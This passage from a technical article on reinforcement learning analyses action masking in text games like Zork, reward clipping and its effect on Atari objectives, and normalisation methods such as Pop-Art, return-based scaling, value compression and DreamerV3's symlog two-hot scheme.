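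They considered a penalty but rejected it as hard to tune and wasteful, since the agent still has to explore the useless commands. They also calculate how many samples Q-learning needs to recognise a command that does nothing. If the best command is worth $V$, this one is worth $\gamma V$, a gap of only $(1-\gamma)V$, and the number of samples grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, which is $10^{10}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a good argument against leaving useless commands unpenalised, but not against a penalty, because a penalty of 1 widens the gap to $1 + (1-\gamma)V$. The argument is also weaker at the $\gamma$ of 0.8 that they used in Zork, where the factor is only 3,125.

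### Results of action elimination

In Zork's egg quest, Zahavy and colleagues gave the agent 9 useful commands and either 200 or 300 commands for taking objects. Both the action-eliminating agent and an ordinary DQN solved the quest with 200 take commands, and with 300 when episodes could last 200 steps. With 300 take commands and a limit of 100 steps, the action-eliminating agent learned considerably faster than the DQN. In the troll quest, the action-eliminating agent had 215 commands and did about as well as an agent given only 35 relevant commands.

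For the whole game, they report the best score reached in each run, averaged over five runs:

| Commands | Score after 1 million steps | Score after 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 131, from a tutorial | 39 | 44 |
| 1,227, mostly verb–object pairs | 16 | 16 |

Elimination also beat an ordinary DQN in the full game, but that DQN received no penalty for refusals. The closest comparison is Yin and May's agent, which was penalised for similar refusals and had nearly the same list of commands. Its score settled at 40 within a million steps. It differs from the elimination agent in its network, step limit and scoring, so the two agents' scores do not show which method is better.

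The drop from 44 to 16 is more informative, because a short list of commands from a winning game is a crude mask, and learned elimination recovered only part of the list's benefit.

Elimination also worked with imperfect signals. In a grid-world test with random errors in the refusals, it kept its advantage over plain Q-learning until the signal was almost completely random.

### Predicting whether a command will change anything

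Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, replaced refusals with a broader test. They call an action admissible if it can change the state of the game. Their classifier estimates the probability $\hat{\xi}$ that a command is admissible, given what the agent has read and typed so far. It learns only from commands the agent has actually tried. They used its estimates in three ways:

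- **Dropout** keeps each command in the list with probability $\hat{\xi}$.
- **Masking** keeps every command with $\hat{\xi}$ of at least 0.001.
- **Consistent Q-learning** keeps all commands but pushes the Q-values of inadmissible ones towards zero.

The masking threshold is very low, so the agent masks a command only when the classifier is almost certain it is invalid. This is sensible because a useless attempt wastes one step, while a wrongly masked command produces no new data to correct the mistake. Dropout occasionally lets the agent try doubtful commands.

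The third method is closer to a penalty, because it lowers an inadmissible command's Q-value to zero. This widens the gap between that command and the best one without changing the reward. *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) also uses refusals to change Q-values and leaves the list of actions as it is.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Playing Text-based Games from Feedback*, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested these three methods on seven cooking games with 8 to 295 commands. None of them improved the final result beyond the easiest game when used alone. Masking worked best of the three when combined with a network that had separate outputs for different scores, which helped the agent keep track of its progress. Only this combination solved the third game. From the fourth game on, it learned faster than the baseline, but its final result was no better.

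In Zork, all their agents stalled at 35 points, before the troll. Knowing which commands had an effect was not enough to find the right sequence.

### Choosing between a mask and a penalty

A mask requires a validity test before every action, during training and usually afterwards. A penalty needs only a signal after the action, and none once training is over. The choice depends mainly on what the code can find out, and when:

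| What the code can find out | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| Which actions are valid, in training and in use | Mask in both |
| Which actions are valid, in training only | Mask in training, with a validity classifier for later use |
| Only whether the last action failed, with hundreds of actions | Learned elimination with a cautious threshold |
| Only whether the last action failed, with few actions | Zero reward for refusals, then a small penalty if they persist |

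The cost of the test matters too. Listing the valid commands with Jericho, for example, may take more time than the mask saves.

A learned mask also needs inputs that show whether an action is valid. In the cooking games that Jain and colleagues used, "put lettuce on counter" works only after the player has picked up the lettuce in another room, so a classifier that receives only the current room's description could mask the command permanently. Zahavy and colleagues included the player's inventory in the input, which helps in such cases, although checking the inventory in Zork uses a turn.

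The mask doesn't have to be complete. In μRTS, a mask covering two of the eight parts of an action was enough to raise the return from below 1 to 40. A designer can mask the actions that are easy to identify and certain to be invalid, and leave the agent to learn to avoid the rest from zero rewards or a small penalty.

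## Clipping rewards to [-1, 1]

Clipping, the last rule in Yin and May's recipe, removes part of the reward, whereas step costs and penalties add to it and masks leave it unchanged. A treasure worth 5 points and one worth 20 both become 1, so clipping can change the best policy even in a game where episodes never end early and the agent never benefits from having an action refused. People accept this risk because clipping keeps the numbers the network has to learn within a known range.

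### Why the size of the reward matters

At the start of training, as noted earlier, the gradient grows in proportion to the reward. The effect gets stronger as training goes on, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, show with a short calculation. Suppose the last layer of the network is linear:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a^\top h_\theta(s) + b_a$$

Here $h_\theta(s)$ is the output of the lower layers, which have weights $\theta$, and $w_a$ is the set of last-layer weights for action $a$. If $\delta$ is the temporal-difference error and $J$ holds the derivatives of $h_\theta$ with respect to $\theta$, the two updates are proportional to

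$$\Delta w_a \propto \delta\, h_\theta(s), \qquad \Delta\theta \propto \delta\, J^\top w_a$$

If every reward doubles, so does $\delta$. The last-layer weights also double once they have adapted to the larger targets. The update to the lower layers is proportional to the product of the two, so it quadruples. The larger update is unnecessary because the larger last-layer weights already give the output the right scale.

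In the Atari game Pong, every reward lies between -1 and 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. Targets 1,600 times as large would make the lower-layer updates about 2.6 million times as large, so a learning rate that suits one game would not work in the other.

Rare large targets can also interfere with learning within a single task. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to read binary numbers below 1,024, but gave it the number 65,535 once in every thousand examples. Ordinary gradient descent did best with a learning rate of about 0.0003, because at higher rates the rare example badly disrupted the weights. At that rate, the network learned almost nothing between large targets. Versions that rescaled the targets could use a rate ten times as high.

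Modern optimizers remove much of this problem. Adam, the most common one, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. When Schaul and colleagues added their own method of rescaling errors to an agent trained with Adam, its overall results on 57 Atari games hardly changed. With plain gradient descent, a similar agent did about as well as random play, whatever the learning rate. Yin and May also used Adam and trained on only one game, so they had little reason to clip on learning-rate grounds.

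### A limit on the Q-values

If no reward is larger than 1 or smaller than -1, no return can be larger than the return from earning 1 at every step forever:

$$|Q(s,a)| \le 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The limit is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 333 at the 0.997 that Schaul and colleagues used. It applies to the true Q-values, but a network's estimates can exceed it when training is going badly. Comparing the estimates with the limit is a handy way to catch errors, because an estimate of 500 at $\gamma = 0.99$ must be wrong.

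Few games come near the limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$. If a reward of 1 arrives once every $n$ steps, the average return is $1/(n(1-\gamma))$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a game that gives this reward on every step has an average return of 100, while one that gives it once in a thousand steps has an average return of 0.1. Clipping evens out the size of rewards but not their frequency, so values still differ by a factor of 1,000 between these two games.

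### Clipping the error, the gradient or the policy instead

"Clipping" can also mean several other limits, and a training script may contain all of them. The table shows what each does when taking the egg in Zork earns 5 points and ends the episode, and the predicted value is 0.

| What the code clips | Immediate effect | Q-value the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The reward becomes 1 | 1 |
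| Temporal-difference error | An error of 5 moves the weights as if it were 1 | 5, after more updates |
| Gradient | If the gradient is too long, the code shortens it but keeps its direction | 5, perhaps after more updates |
| PPO's probability ratio | One batch of data can change the policy only so far | Does not apply |

Clipping the error to [-1, 1] is the same as training with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

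$$L(\delta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 1 \\ |\delta| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope of the Huber loss is $\delta$ for small errors and never exceeds 1 in size. The agent can still learn that one treasure is worth four times as much as another, as long as the outcome is predictable.

The Huber loss also distorts values when outcomes are random. Suppose one command gives 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, another always gives 1 point, and the episode ends after either. A squared loss would value the first command at its average reward, 10. Under the Huber loss, its estimate $q$ settles where the expected gradient is zero, at $0.9q = 0.1 \times 1$, or about 0.11. The agent therefore chooses the second command. Clipping the reward leads to the same choice, with estimates of 0.1 and 1.

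PPO's clipping has nothing to do with the size of rewards. The algorithm compares an action's new probability with its old one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the two probabilities and $\hat{A}$, the advantage, is an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.1 to 0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.25 and turned out well earns no further credit once its probability passes 0.30. An action that turned out badly earns no further credit for falling below 0.20. The advantage itself can be of any size, so a PPO agent may or may not clip its rewards as well.

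Yin and May confuse reward clipping with Huber loss. They describe their rule as "a variant of Huber loss" and praise it as robust to outliers, but it changes the reward itself, and the loss function they print is an ordinary squared error. With a Huber loss and no reward clipping, their agent could have learned that the egg is worth 5.

### Sign clipping, range clipping and what libraries do

Mnih and colleagues introduced sign clipping in 2013 so that one learning rate would work for all seven of their Atari games. They clipped rewards only during training and measured performance by the actual game scores. They noted one drawback, that the agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones.

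Later papers usually describe the rule in the 2015 version of DQN as clipping to [-1, 1]. In Atari, this gives the same result as the original rule. Scores there are whole numbers, so every nonzero reward is at least 1 in size, and both rules turn it into 1 or -1. The difference matters only when someone adds a fractional reward, such as a step cost of 0.1.

It is therefore worth reading a library's code before adding a step cost. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists clipping to [-1, 1] as the default in three widely used sets of Atari tools: Gymnasium, Dopamine, and the one that Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL share. But Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* and OpenRL's *atari wrappers* both take the sign of the reward. Gymnasium's documentation page on editing rewards, *Reward Wrappers*, instead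 uses clipping to a range as its example.

The Stable-Baselines3 code repeats each action for four frames and adds up the rewards before it takes the sign, so two separate points within those frames count as one. It takes the sign at the end of its processing, so the sign also applies to hand-made rewards added earlier. If a designer subtracts 0.1 from each reward before passing the game to this code, every uneventful step comes out as -1. Subtracting it afterwards keeps the step cost at 0.1.

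### The Zork recipe in a different order

The same choice arises in Zork. The table shows the reward after applying Yin and May's step cost and negative-feedback penalty and then clipping by range, as they did, or by sign. The last column shows the reward when the game's points are clipped before the penalties are subtracted. The final row assumes that the game deducts 10 points when the player dies.

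| Event | Points | Points minus penalties | Range clip last | Sign clip last | Range clip first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0 | -0.1 | -0.1 | -1 | -0.1 |
| Refused command | 0 | -1.1 | -1 | -1 | -1.1 |
| Taking the egg | 5 | 4.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dying | -10 | -10.1 | -1 | -1 | -1.1 |

Sign clipping after the penalties cancels the negative-feedback penalty and makes the step cost ten times as large as intended. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the four-step egg quest has a return of

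$$-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 + 0.729 \approx -1.98$$

instead of 0.458, so an agent with any quick way to end the game would do better to use it. Sign clipping is harmless if it comes before the penalties, because for whole-number points it then gives the same rewards as the last column.

Range clipping preserves the step cost whether it is applied before or after the step cost is added, but it reduces the number of steps a large treasure can offset. With a step cost of 0.1 and no discounting, a treasure worth 5 points offsets 50 steps without clipping and about 10 with it. Suppose the player is at an exit that ends the game, and fetching the treasure first would take 20 extra steps. Without clipping, the detour has a return of 5 - 2 = 3. With clipping, the return is about -1, so the best policy is to leave without the treasure. A designer who clips rewards should therefore compare the step cost with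 1, whatever the treasure is worth in the game.

Clipping also shrinks large penalties. With this step cost and $\gamma = 0.99$, wandering forever adds up to a discounted penalty of 10, so the penalty for dying must be at least 10 to make death no better. The 10.1 in the table is just enough, but clipping reduces it to 1, which is less than the total penalty for wandering 11 more steps. An agent that expects no reward within those steps gets a higher return by dying at once. Clipping before adding the step cost only raises the figure to 12 steps.

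It is still better to clip the points first, because the refusal penalty then keeps the size that the designer chose, and a penalty that grows with each repetition can keep growing. Rewards can then fall outside [-1, 1], but the lowest possible one is -2.1, which is little harder to learn from than -1. With either order, the agent cannot tell from the reward whether it has died or typed a command that the game refused. This is another reason for a smaller refusal penalty. With clipping first and the 1/40 penalty that Dupty and colleagues used, the reward would be -0.125 for a refusal and -1.1 for a death.

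### Double DQN with and without clipping

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested what happens when clipping is switched off. They trained Double DQN, a version of DQN that uses one copy of the network to choose the next action in the learning target and an older copy to estimate its value. They compared three versions on 57 Atari games:

- one that clipped rewards and temporal-difference errors to [-1, 1], as usual
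- one that clipped neither
- one that clipped neither but used Pop-Art, which continually rescales the learning targets to a standard size

For each game they recorded the median length of the gradient during training. With clipping, the medians for 95% of the games spanned almost four orders of magnitude. Without clipping, the medians spanned more than six, so a learning rate that was right for one game could be a million times too high for another. With Pop-Art, they spanned less than two orders of magnitude, from about 1 to 20.

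These figures support the case for addressing scale, but they don't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because the second version dropped both kinds of clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues also expected this version to play worse, but give game scores only for the other two. The spread of four orders of magnitude that remains with clipping is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which the frequency of rewards alone makes values differ by a factor of 1,000.

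They then compared scores after 200 million frames. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points in its favour, but individual games changed enormously:

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | -20.7 | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
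| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Skiing | -17,098 | -4,337 | -9,022 | -13,585 |

Pong is a useful control because its rewards already lie between -1 and 1, so clipping does not change them. The two agents scored almost the same on it.

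The paper also reports a mean difference of +34%, which doesn't seem to match its own list of scores. In Video Pinball, the human tester scored only 1,411 points more than random play. The Pop-Art agent's deficit of about 254,000 points in that game is roughly 18,000 percentage points when divided by that gap. This would lower the mean over 57 games by about 315 percentage points, more than the gains in the other games could offset. The count of 32 games and the median are more reliable, and both suggest a draw.

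The scores for the clipped agent come from an earlier paper, so some of the differences may reflect other details of training. But the gaps in Centipede and Star Gunner are large enough to suggest that the two agents were optimizing different objectives.

### Counting rewards instead of adding them up

When points are whole numbers, clipping turns every positive reward into 1. If we ignore discounting and negative rewards, an agent that collects $N$ rewards with an average size of $m$ scores $N \times m$, but its clipped return is $N$. The score and the clipped return rank all policies in the same order if $m$ is the same for every policy. Clipping favors the wrong policy when the policy that collects the most rewards has such a low average reward that another policy outscores it.

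Ms. Pac-Man has this trade-off. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the value of a pellet as 25 points and that of a ghost as 100 or more. If the player can either eat ten pellets or catch a 1,600-point ghost in the same time, the pellets bring 250 points and the ghost 1,600. After clipping, the ten pellets are worth 10 and the ghost 1. The agent trained on clipped rewards did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent chased ghosts and scored 83% more.

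In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent, which learned from the true rewards, scored lower than the clipped agent. It learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which is a safer way to play. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute the result to the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, both agents considered only rewards within about the next dozen seconds, so the Pop-Art agent could not weigh the early points against its prospects in later levels. The clipped agent's strategy of collecting many small rewards happened to work better over a whole game.

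Clipping also seems to happen to suit much of Atari. Schaul and colleagues compared several ways of handling reward scale on the 57 games, with one training run per game, and clipping gave the highest mean score. Adam already handled most of the scale problem in their agent, so the gain probably came from the changed objective rather than from more stable updates. They attribute the result to the design of the games, many of which reward a player who keeps scoring, regardless of how much each event is worth.

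Another of their agents learned from clipped and unclipped rewards at the same time, and before each episode it used real scores to choose which of the two to pursue. Schaul and colleagues think that a good part of its success came from being able to pursue clipped rewards.

They also plotted the score of each training episode against the number of rewards collected in it. In the games they show, agents trained on clipped rewards tended to collect more rewards, and agents trained on raw rewards tended to score higher. Ms. Pac-Man was among the exceptions, since an agent that pursued clipped rewards could reach the higher score. This conflicts with the earlier result for that game. The two experiments used different agents, and a stronger agent may survive long enough for pellets to add more to its score than ghosts do. Ms. Pac-Man is a clear example of how clipping changes the objective,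 but these results don't establish that clipping lowers the score.

Clipping is harder to defend in Bowling and Skiing, which Schaul and colleagues say it makes impossible to solve. In Bowling, knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward of 1 as knocking down ten, so the agent has no incentive to aim for more pins. The Bowling scores in the table are consistent with this, with 68 for the clipped agent, 102 for Pop-Art and 161 for the human.

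In Skiing, clipping turns the large negative reward on every step into -1. A step with an unusually large penalty then gets the same reward as any other, so the agent learns only to finish in fewer steps. The clipped agent still scored better than the Pop-Art agent. Without clipping, an agent can in principle learn the right policy, but value learning becomes slow again, as described earlier. Both agents scored far below the human tester.

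Counting rewards is therefore a reasonable substitute for summing them when the rewards are similar in size, or when the behaviour that earns small rewards also leads to large ones. It is a poor substitute when the size of a reward measures how well the agent did, when the agent must give up several small rewards for a large one, or when a single large loss matters more than many small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise argue that clipping is less general than it looks, because it assumes that frequent rewards are good ones. This makes it less likely that clipping would help Yin and May's agent generalize to all other games, as they hoped.

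In Zork, clipping does no harm to a perfect player with enough time, because a player who wins all 350 points also collects the highest possible number of rewards. For an agent that reaches only a few treasures before the step limit, maximizing the number of rewards can differ from maximizing the score, because clipping gives the agent no reason to go for the most valuable treasures.

### Rewards the agent cannot fully observe

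Castro describes the same loss of information as making the reward partly unobservable, as the state often is. In the standard theory, the agent may not see the full state of the game, but it does see the reward. With clipping, rewards of 1 and 1,000 look identical to the agent, even if they arise in very different situations.

If the goal is to maximize the clipped return, the agent observes everything it needs. But if the goal is to maximize the raw score, the agent lacks the original reward sizes, and more training doesn't supply them. Adding memory, the usual remedy for hidden state, doesn't help either, because the sizes never reach the agent as rewards. The running score may well be visible on the screen, but nothing in the training encourages the network to use it.

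Castro uses this example to argue that researchers should state exactly how their code differs from the problem their equations describe. Atari agents train on clipped, discounted rewards, but researchers compare them by unclipped, undiscounted scores, so a new algorithm can look weak because it optimizes the clipped objective too well.

### Where clipping is still standard

Clipping is still the norm in Atari research. All three toolkits on Castro's list apply it by default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes clipping as part of standard DQN and lists it among PPO implementation details. It also warns that the resulting policy can make sense under the clipped reward but be poor under the true one. Clipping persists partly out of habit, since an agent trained without it is hard to compare with ten years of published scores.

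For language models, the few published tests show small effects. *LongR* (2026) trains a model to reason over long documents with a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Replacing everything below -1 with -1 raised the overall test score from 36.23% to 36.98%, with gains of 0.56 to 1.04 points on each of five subsets. These gains are small, and they come from a single comparison. This clip also discards less information than the one in Atari, because it merges only the very bad outcomes and keeps all the good ones distinguishable.

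*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried six clipping ranges on a small model that solves school mathematics problems. The rewards came from a second model, trained on expert solutions. The table shows the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt:

| Range | Solved |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 54% |
| -1 to 1 | 57% |
| -3 to 3 | 54% |
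| -5 to 5 | 58% |
| -10 to 10 | 52% |
| No clipping | 58% |

Each figure is uncertain by about two points, and there is no trend from narrow to wide clipping ranges. The paper concludes that clipping is of secondary importance there, at least once other measures have made training stable.

Clipping has a clearer benefit in robot control, where a reward often combines a main term with a penalty that can become very large. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (September 2026) tests this on a two-link pendulum and a robot arm, which must each reach a position and hold it. The paper caps only the penalty for moving fast. Without the cap, rare moments of high speed produced extreme returns, and the value network's squared error was much larger. The cap let agents recover much of their performance at penalty weights where the uncapped reward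 had failed, without reducing it at low weights, where training already worked. The performance results come from five training runs per setting, but the measurements of returns and errors come from only one.

Capping one term works because the designer knows which term produces the outliers. In Zork, they come from the points for treasures, since the designer keeps the step cost and the penalty small.

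## Normalising or compressing values instead of clipping

An agent that must learn to prefer a 20-point treasure to a 5-point egg needs rewards that preserve the difference between them. Several methods leave the rewards unchanged and shrink a later quantity, such as the learning targets, the temporal-difference errors or the signal that trains the policy. Dividing by one common factor preserves the objective, but compressing values with a curve, such as a logarithm, can change which policy is best when outcomes depend on chance.

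### Pop-Art: changing the scale without changing the predictions

Pop-Art is the method that replaced clipping in the Double DQN comparison. The last layer of the network outputs a normalised number, and the code converts it back into points:

$$Q(s,a) = \sigma\left(w_a^\top h_\theta(s) + b_a\right) + \mu$$

Here $\mu$ is a running mean of the learning targets and $\sigma$ is their running standard deviation. For each new target $Y$, measured in points, the algorithm of van Hasselt and colleagues does the following:

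1. Update the mean of the targets and the mean of their squares, using a small step size $\beta$:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2$$

2. Compute the new spread, $\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{\nu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{new}}^2}$.
3. Rescale the last layer so that every prediction in points stays where it was:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

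4. Take a gradient step towards the normalised target, $(Y - \mu_{\text{new}})/\sigma_{\text{new}}$.

Suppose that $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 10^{-4}$, and that the agent meets its first target of 1,600. The mean rises to 0.16 and the spread to about 16.03, so the normalised target is 99.8. For another state, which the network valued at 0.5 points, step 3 lowers the last layer's output from 0.5 to about 0.021. Converting this back into points gives 16.03 × 0.021 + 0.16 ≈ 0.5, as before.

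The result of 99.8 is close to the highest possible. Whatever targets arrive, their normalised size never exceeds

$$\left|\frac{Y - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

which is about 100 for $\beta = 10^{-4}$ and 3 for $\beta = 0.1$. The bound holds because the statistics take in the new target before the network trains on it.

In the test with binary numbers described earlier, van Hasselt and colleagues also tried the normalisation without step 3, the rescaling of the last layer. Each rare large target then shifted the predictions for all the ordinary numbers, and the error stayed high for some time. This version worked best with a $\beta$ of $10^{-4}$, which kept the shifts small, but its errors were still much larger than those of full Pop-Art, which worked best with a $\beta$ of about 0.3.

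For plain gradient descent, an equivalent method needs no change to the last layer. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that dividing the updates of all lower layers by $\sigma^2$, while leaving the last layer's updates alone, gives the same predictions throughout training. The division cancels the fourfold increase in the lower layers' updates when rewards double.

Pop-Art doesn't change the best policy, because the code undoes the normalisation before it computes the next target. The drawbacks are that you have to choose a second step size and, in the standard form, the code has to overwrite the last layer's weights at every update.

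### Return-based scaling: dividing the error

Schaul and colleagues wanted a method with nothing to tune. Their return-based scaling leaves the targets and predictions in points and divides each temporal-difference error $\delta$ by a number $\sigma$, where

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{V}[R] + \mathbb{V}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

$\mathbb{V}$ stands for variance, $R$ for the reward and $G$ for the return. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally a constant, but here it has a variance because Schaul and colleagues count it as zero on the last step of an episode, when there is no future to discount. For episodes of $T$ steps, its variance is roughly $\gamma^2/T$.

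The second term is needed when rewards hardly vary, as with a constant step cost. If an agent's only reward is -0.1 on each of 600 steps, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward variance is zero, so the common practice of dividing rewards by their standard deviation would fail. The variance of $\gamma$ is about 0.0016 and the average squared return is about 75, which gives $\sigma \approx 0.35$. An early error of -0.1 becomes about -0.29.

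The code estimates these statistics from everything the agent has experienced so far. Before the first reward, $\sigma$ is zero, so it needs a floor, which Schaul and colleagues set at the noise level of a new network, about 0.01. The code also has to include an unusually large reward in the statistics before the agent learns from that reward. This is easy in a simple program, but takes some care when many machines collect data at once.

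Schaul and colleagues advise against dividing by the size of recent errors instead of using the formula. As predictions improve, the errors shrink, and dividing by them magnifies whatever noise remains. In a small regression test, this method sped up learning at first, but then the error repeatedly jumped a thousandfold.

On the 57 Atari games, return-based scaling made no real difference to an agent with a single value output, but it greatly improved an agent with ten, which used five discount factors and both clipped and raw rewards. Without scaling, the outputs for raw rewards and long horizons dominated the loss, and the ten-output agent did about as well as the single-output one. Pop-Art nearly matched return-based scaling on most measures, but its median score was much lower.

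In the game Asterix, the score counter has six digits and resets at a million, so the agent receives a reward of -1,000,000 when it resets. Return-based scaling coped with this, but the Pop-Art agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Schaul and colleagues attribute the collapses to Pop-Art's short memory, which makes its scale jump. Their settings may also have contributed. They used $\beta = 0.001$, which should limit normalised targets to about 32, but they also capped the scale at 1,000, so a target of -1,000,000 still has a normalised size of about 1,000.

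### Compressing values with a square root

Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compress the Q-values with a curve:

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01$$

A value of 10 becomes 2.42 and a value of 1,600 becomes 55.01, so a ratio of 160 shrinks to about 23. The curve has an exact inverse, which the algorithm needs at every step:

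$$h^{-1}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,(u^2 - 1), \qquad u = \frac{-1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\varepsilon\,(1 + \varepsilon + |x|)}}{2\varepsilon}$$

The network learns compressed Q-values. To form a target, the code expands the next state's value into points, discounts it, adds the reward and compresses the sum:

$$y = h\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\left(\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)\right)$$

Pohlen and colleagues call this the transformed Bellman operator. If the best action in the next state has a compressed value of 55.01, its uncompressed value is 1,600. With a reward of 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $h(0.99 \times 1{,}600) = h(1{,}584) \approx 54.65$.

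Compressing each reward and then running ordinary Q-learning is simpler than compressing the total, but it changes the objective in much the same way as clipping. In the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent chooses between ten pellets worth 25 points each and a ghost worth 1,600. Without discounting, ten pellets compressed individually with $\ln(z+1)$ add up to 32.6 and the compressed ghost is worth 7.4, so the agent goes for the pellets. If the curve is applied to the total instead, the pellets are worth only 5.5 and the agent goes for the ghost.

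Pohlen and colleagues trained a DQN-style agent on 42 Atari games with raw rewards, $\gamma = 0.999$ and recorded games by a human expert. It scored at least as high as the average human on 39 games, or 40 with a larger network. In Bowling, where clipping removes the difference between one pin and ten, the agent scored 216, compared with 161 for the average human. Rainbow, a strong agent trained on clipped rewards, scored 30, slightly less than random play. Some of the improvement came from the recordings, since an earlier agent that also learned from them had reached 97.

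Pohlen and colleagues tested the curve more directly by removing it and keeping everything else. On a subset of six games, training remained stable, but performance was significantly worse. Performance was also significantly worse when they replaced the curve with Pop-Art. They suspect Pop-Art did worse because the expert's recordings put very high rewards into the training data from the start, before Pop-Art's statistics had adapted. That is plausible if $\beta$ was small, since even the guaranteed limit on targets is then loose.

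### How compression misjudges chance

Compressing the targets keeps values in the right order if every action has a fixed result, and Pohlen and colleagues prove that their operator finds the best policy in that case. If outcomes are random, the network learns the average of the compressed values. When returns are positive, this is lower than the result of averaging the values first and then compressing.

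For example, one command gives 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, another always gives 5 points, and the episode ends after either. The first is worth 10 points on average, but with $h$ and a squared loss, the network learns a value of $0.1 \times h(100) \approx 1.005$ for it, which corresponds to only 2.9 points. The agent therefore chooses the second command, which is worth less on average.

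Pohlen and colleagues also prove that repeated updates converge to a single set of values in environments with random outcomes if $\gamma$ is small enough. For their curve, the proof requires $\gamma$ below about 0.02. They trained with $\gamma = 0.999$, which the proof does not cover, so the evidence that the method works in games with random outcomes is experimental.

Compression also makes small differences harder to detect at high values. A difference of 0.1, such as one step cost, becomes about 0.05 near zero after compression with $h$, but only about 0.002 near 1,600. In a game with very large scores, the network may be unable to distinguish a small step cost from its own errors.

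### DreamerV3: a logarithm, bins and percentiles

DreamerV3 is an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on play that it imagines with that model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from Atari to Minecraft. To do this, it had to handle rewards of very different sizes without clipping. Its main tool is a curve called symlog, with symexp as the inverse:

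$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1), \qquad \text{symexp}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\left(e^{|x|}-1\right)$$

The table compares the two curves with clipping. For simplicity, the value is the reward for an action that ends the episode.

| Value | Clipped | $h$ | Symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.1 | -0.1 | -0.05 | -0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 55.01 | 7.38 |

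Symlog leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones much more than $h$ does, so it causes larger errors in value estimates when returns are random. In the example with the 100-point gamble, a network trained with symlog and a squared loss would estimate the gamble's value at 0.59 points, less than a guaranteed 1 point.

Hafner and colleagues avoid this for rewards and returns with a method called symexp two-hot. The network spreads probability over a fixed row of bins instead of outputting one number. The bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, and the prediction is the average of their positions, weighted by probability. A target between two bins is represented by weights on those bins, chosen so that the weighted average of their positions is exactly the target. With 255 bins, two neighbours lie at about 1,399 and 1,638, and a target of 1,600 puts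 a weight of 0.16 on the lower one and 0.84 on the upper.

The network learns to predict these weights as in a classification problem. The gradient for each bin's logit is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so its size never exceeds 1, whether the target is 5 or 5 million. The average is also correct when outcomes are random. For the gamble, the network learns to put 90% of the probability at zero and the rest around 100, for an average of 10 points.

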